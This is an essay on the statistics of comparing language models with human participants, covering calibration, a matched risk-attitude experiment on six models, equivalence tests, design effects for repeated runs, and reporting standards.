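Testing claims handlers is expensive, so the insurer might use a model to predict what additional handlers would do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts two ways of justifying such predictions. In heuristic validation, researchers check that a model matches people in some cases and then trust it in similar ones. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers for a sample of the cases they care about and use those answers to correct the model's predictions.

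Heuristic validation can help researchers decide which studies to run, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about people. It works only if the model hasn't seen the test cases in training and its errors are unrelated to what the researchers are studying. A model that predicts 90% of the handlers' decisions correctly but makes most of its mistakes on claims from older customers would misrepresent how handlers treat those customers. In a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues, predictions that were 90% accurate biased the final estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

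One common method of calibration estimates the human average as

H − λ(M₁ − M₂)

where H is the average of the human answers, M₁ is the average of the model's predictions for those same cases, and M₂ is the average of its predictions for a much larger set of similar cases. The weight λ is larger when the model predicts people well.

Suppose 100 handlers approve 40% of their claims. The model predicts that they would approve 50% of these claims but only 46% of 10,000 others from the same pile. These predictions suggest that the handlers happened to get claims that were easier to approve. With λ = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 40 − 0.5 × 4 = 38%. The model's predictions are about 10 points too high, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the same error is in both M₁ and M₂ and cancels out.

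The gains so far have been modest. One team added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was about as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. For a simple average, n human answers and N further predictions are worth

n / (1 − r²N/(n + N))

human answers, where r is the correlation between the predictions and what people actually chose. A gain of this size corresponds to an r of about 0.35, and even unlimited predictions would raise the total only to about 11,400. Calibration prevents a poor predictor from biasing the estimate, but can't make it informative.

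Calibration also helps only with the human side of a comparison, since a model can predict people without acting like them.

### A matched experiment on risk

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave the same three tasks to 100 people and six models to separate how dangerous a participant thinks a situation is from how boldly the participant acts on that belief. Two investors who each put half their money into a volatile stock look equally bold, but if one thinks the market is calm and the other expects turmoil, the second is taking what they believe is a bigger risk.

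- In the drone task, the participant steers a drone across a grid with obstacles while a hidden wind pushes it off course, and then rates how dangerous the flight was from 0 to 100. Heading straight for the goal counts as bold, and making many corrections counts as cautious.
- In the triage task, the participant watches a simulated patient's vital signs change, rates the patient's risk, and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Giving a patient a less urgent level counts as bolder.
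- In the investment task, the participant sees the recent prices of three assets, rates the risk in the market, and divides money among them. Putting more into the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

Sun's team sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For each participant, they then fitted a curve E(x) that gives the expected category when the perceived danger is x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score for risk attitude is the average height of the curve:

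A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

The score is 3 if a participant's expected category falls in a straight line from 5, when there seems to be no danger, to 1, when the danger seems extreme. The steepness of the curve shows how strongly the participant reacts to danger.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving out an exception after seeing the results is normally suspicious, but this pattern is probably real. If the order in each task were random, the chance of finding any five models in the same order across all three would be less than 1 in 2,000. The models' order on sensitivity to danger changed from task to task.

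The human results ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the human average. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training pushes models toward a middle position. But the narrower range is partly due to sample size, since six people drawn at random from the 100 would typically span only about half the range of the whole group. Each model also completed every task 100 times, while people had at most 15 minutes per task. With less data per person, the human scores are probably noisier, which makes people look more varied than they are. Comparing standard deviations after allowing for this noise would be a fairer test.

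Differences in the interface also limit the comparison with people. Sun and colleagues call the interfaces identical in their methods section, but explain in an appendix that people used graphical screens while models received text. In the investment task, people saw price charts and models got a list of 60 numbers for each asset. All six models received the same text, so this difference can't explain how the models ranked against each other.

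Separating belief from action removes some of the problem. If a chart only makes the market look more dangerous than a list of numbers does, the analysis accounts for that through the danger ratings. But the ratings can't measure whether a screen changes how people act on their beliefs, for example by making it tedious to correct the drone's course. Sun and colleagues could check for this by giving some people the text version, or by having the models operate the screens.

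Another weakness of the drone task is that participants rated the danger only after the flight. A pilot who flew boldly and hit several walls may have rated the flight as more dangerous because of the collisions, and would then seem to have knowingly taken a greater risk.

Sun and colleagues don't treat the human results as a standard of correct behavior, which seems right. Their participants had about five minutes of training for each task. A hospital that wanted to know whether a model was bolder at triage than its own staff would need to compare it with experienced triage nurses.

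### Showing that a model matches people

Return to the insurer, and suppose 100 handlers each decide one doubtful claim and approve 40% of them. The model makes 1,000 decisions and approves 45%. (These numbers are invented too.) If we treat all the decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 50% for the handlers and 42% to 48% for the model. The standard error of the gap is

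√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/1,000) ≈ 0.051

so the gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +15.

This gap isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the model is as strict as the staff. The data are also compatible with a model that approves 15 points more than they do. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on checking that smaller versions of models perform as well as the originals, notes that a small enough test can't detect any difference.

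To show that two rates are nearly the same, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, here 5 points, and then test whether they can reject both a true gap of −5 or lower and a true gap of +5 or higher. With the usual 5% threshold for each, they can reject both if the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The insurer's 90% interval runs from about −3 to +13, so the model fails the test.

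More model runs would hardly help, because about 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 100 handlers. Even if the insurer knew the model's rate perfectly and both true rates were exactly 40%, it would need about 820 handlers for an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 5 points of each other.

The margin should reflect how large a difference would matter in practice. The insurer might choose 5 points because a larger gap would cost more than the model saves. In a comparison between models, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the differences of interest are 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. A very small margin can make the test impractical. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of 0.05 for standardized effects. With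 that margin, an 80% chance of passing would require nearly 7,000 people in each condition, even if the model's effect were known exactly and equal to the human one.

When whole distributions are compared, a model's distance from a human sample is also hard to interpret without knowing how far away a second human sample would be. Suppose two random samples of 100 people from the same population choose among five equally popular options. On average, one would have to change about 11% of the answers in one sample to make its totals match the other's, purely because of chance.

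### Why repeated runs are not participants

The interval from −5 to +15 is too narrow if many of the model's 1,000 decisions concern the same claims. Handlers differ in history and temperament, so the insurer learns more about handlers by testing another one, but it learns little from running the model again on the same claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that such runs may be independent draws from one model's possible answers, but warns that treating them as independent people makes confidence intervals too narrow.

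A standard formula for the size of the problem, which *GYROval* applies to language models, is the design effect:

D = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs on each claim and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same claim. Dividing the total number of runs by D gives the effective sample size. Suppose each handler judged a different claim and the model judged 20 claims 50 times each, for 1,000 runs. If ρ is 0.2, D is 10.8 and the effective sample size is about 93. The 95% interval for the gap then widens to between −9 and +19. If the model always decides a given claim the same way, ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 20, and the interval widens to between about −19 and +29.

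For the same cost, the insurer could have had the model decide 1,000 different claims once each. Ideally, these would include the 100 claims that the handlers judged, so that differences between claims affect the model and the handlers equally. If the insurer drew the claims at random from a defined pile, it could also generalize the results to the rest of the pile.

What counts as one observation depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting models when comparing several models, and prompts when testing how one model responds to different wordings. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their answers as one observation. In one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated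 the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

By this reasoning, using the risk experiment to make a claim about language models in general would mean relying on six observations, no matter how many times each model flew the drone. The usual corrections for grouped data are also unreliable when there are few groups. According to *GYROval*, tests that should have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12% with panels of 11 to 20 models.

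### What to report

Readers can check most of these points only if researchers disclose them, and many don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and of those, just one gave a time limit for the participants and just one gave their screen resolution.

Capability testing offers a useful example of what to disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Under the standard, developers should describe the people in a human baseline and how they were recruited, report their results, and explain how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer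 another comparison. Developers should also report the exact model version, an example question and answer, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty.

The standard covers how clearly developers report a test, so a fully described test can meet the standard even if the test is poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports on leading models from spring 2025 and found noticeable gaps. Example questions and details of how developers prompted the models were among the weakest areas of reporting across the industry.

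Most of these items apply equally to tests of dispositions, but prompting needs different treatment. Developers should try hard to bring out a model's best performance in a capability test, but in a disposition test, encouragement can change the behavior being measured. They should therefore report disposition results under the instructions the model will have in use. They should also state the desired behavior and where it comes from, the differences in stakes and role, and any signs that the model recognized the test.

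McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state what results would have contradicted their conclusions, and whether they wrote this down beforehand. The insurer could commit to rejecting the model if the 95% interval for its difference from the handlers includes a gap of 10 points or more. With only 100 handlers, the insurer would reject a model with the same underlying approval rate as theirs about half the time, so it would know before starting that it needed to test more handlers.
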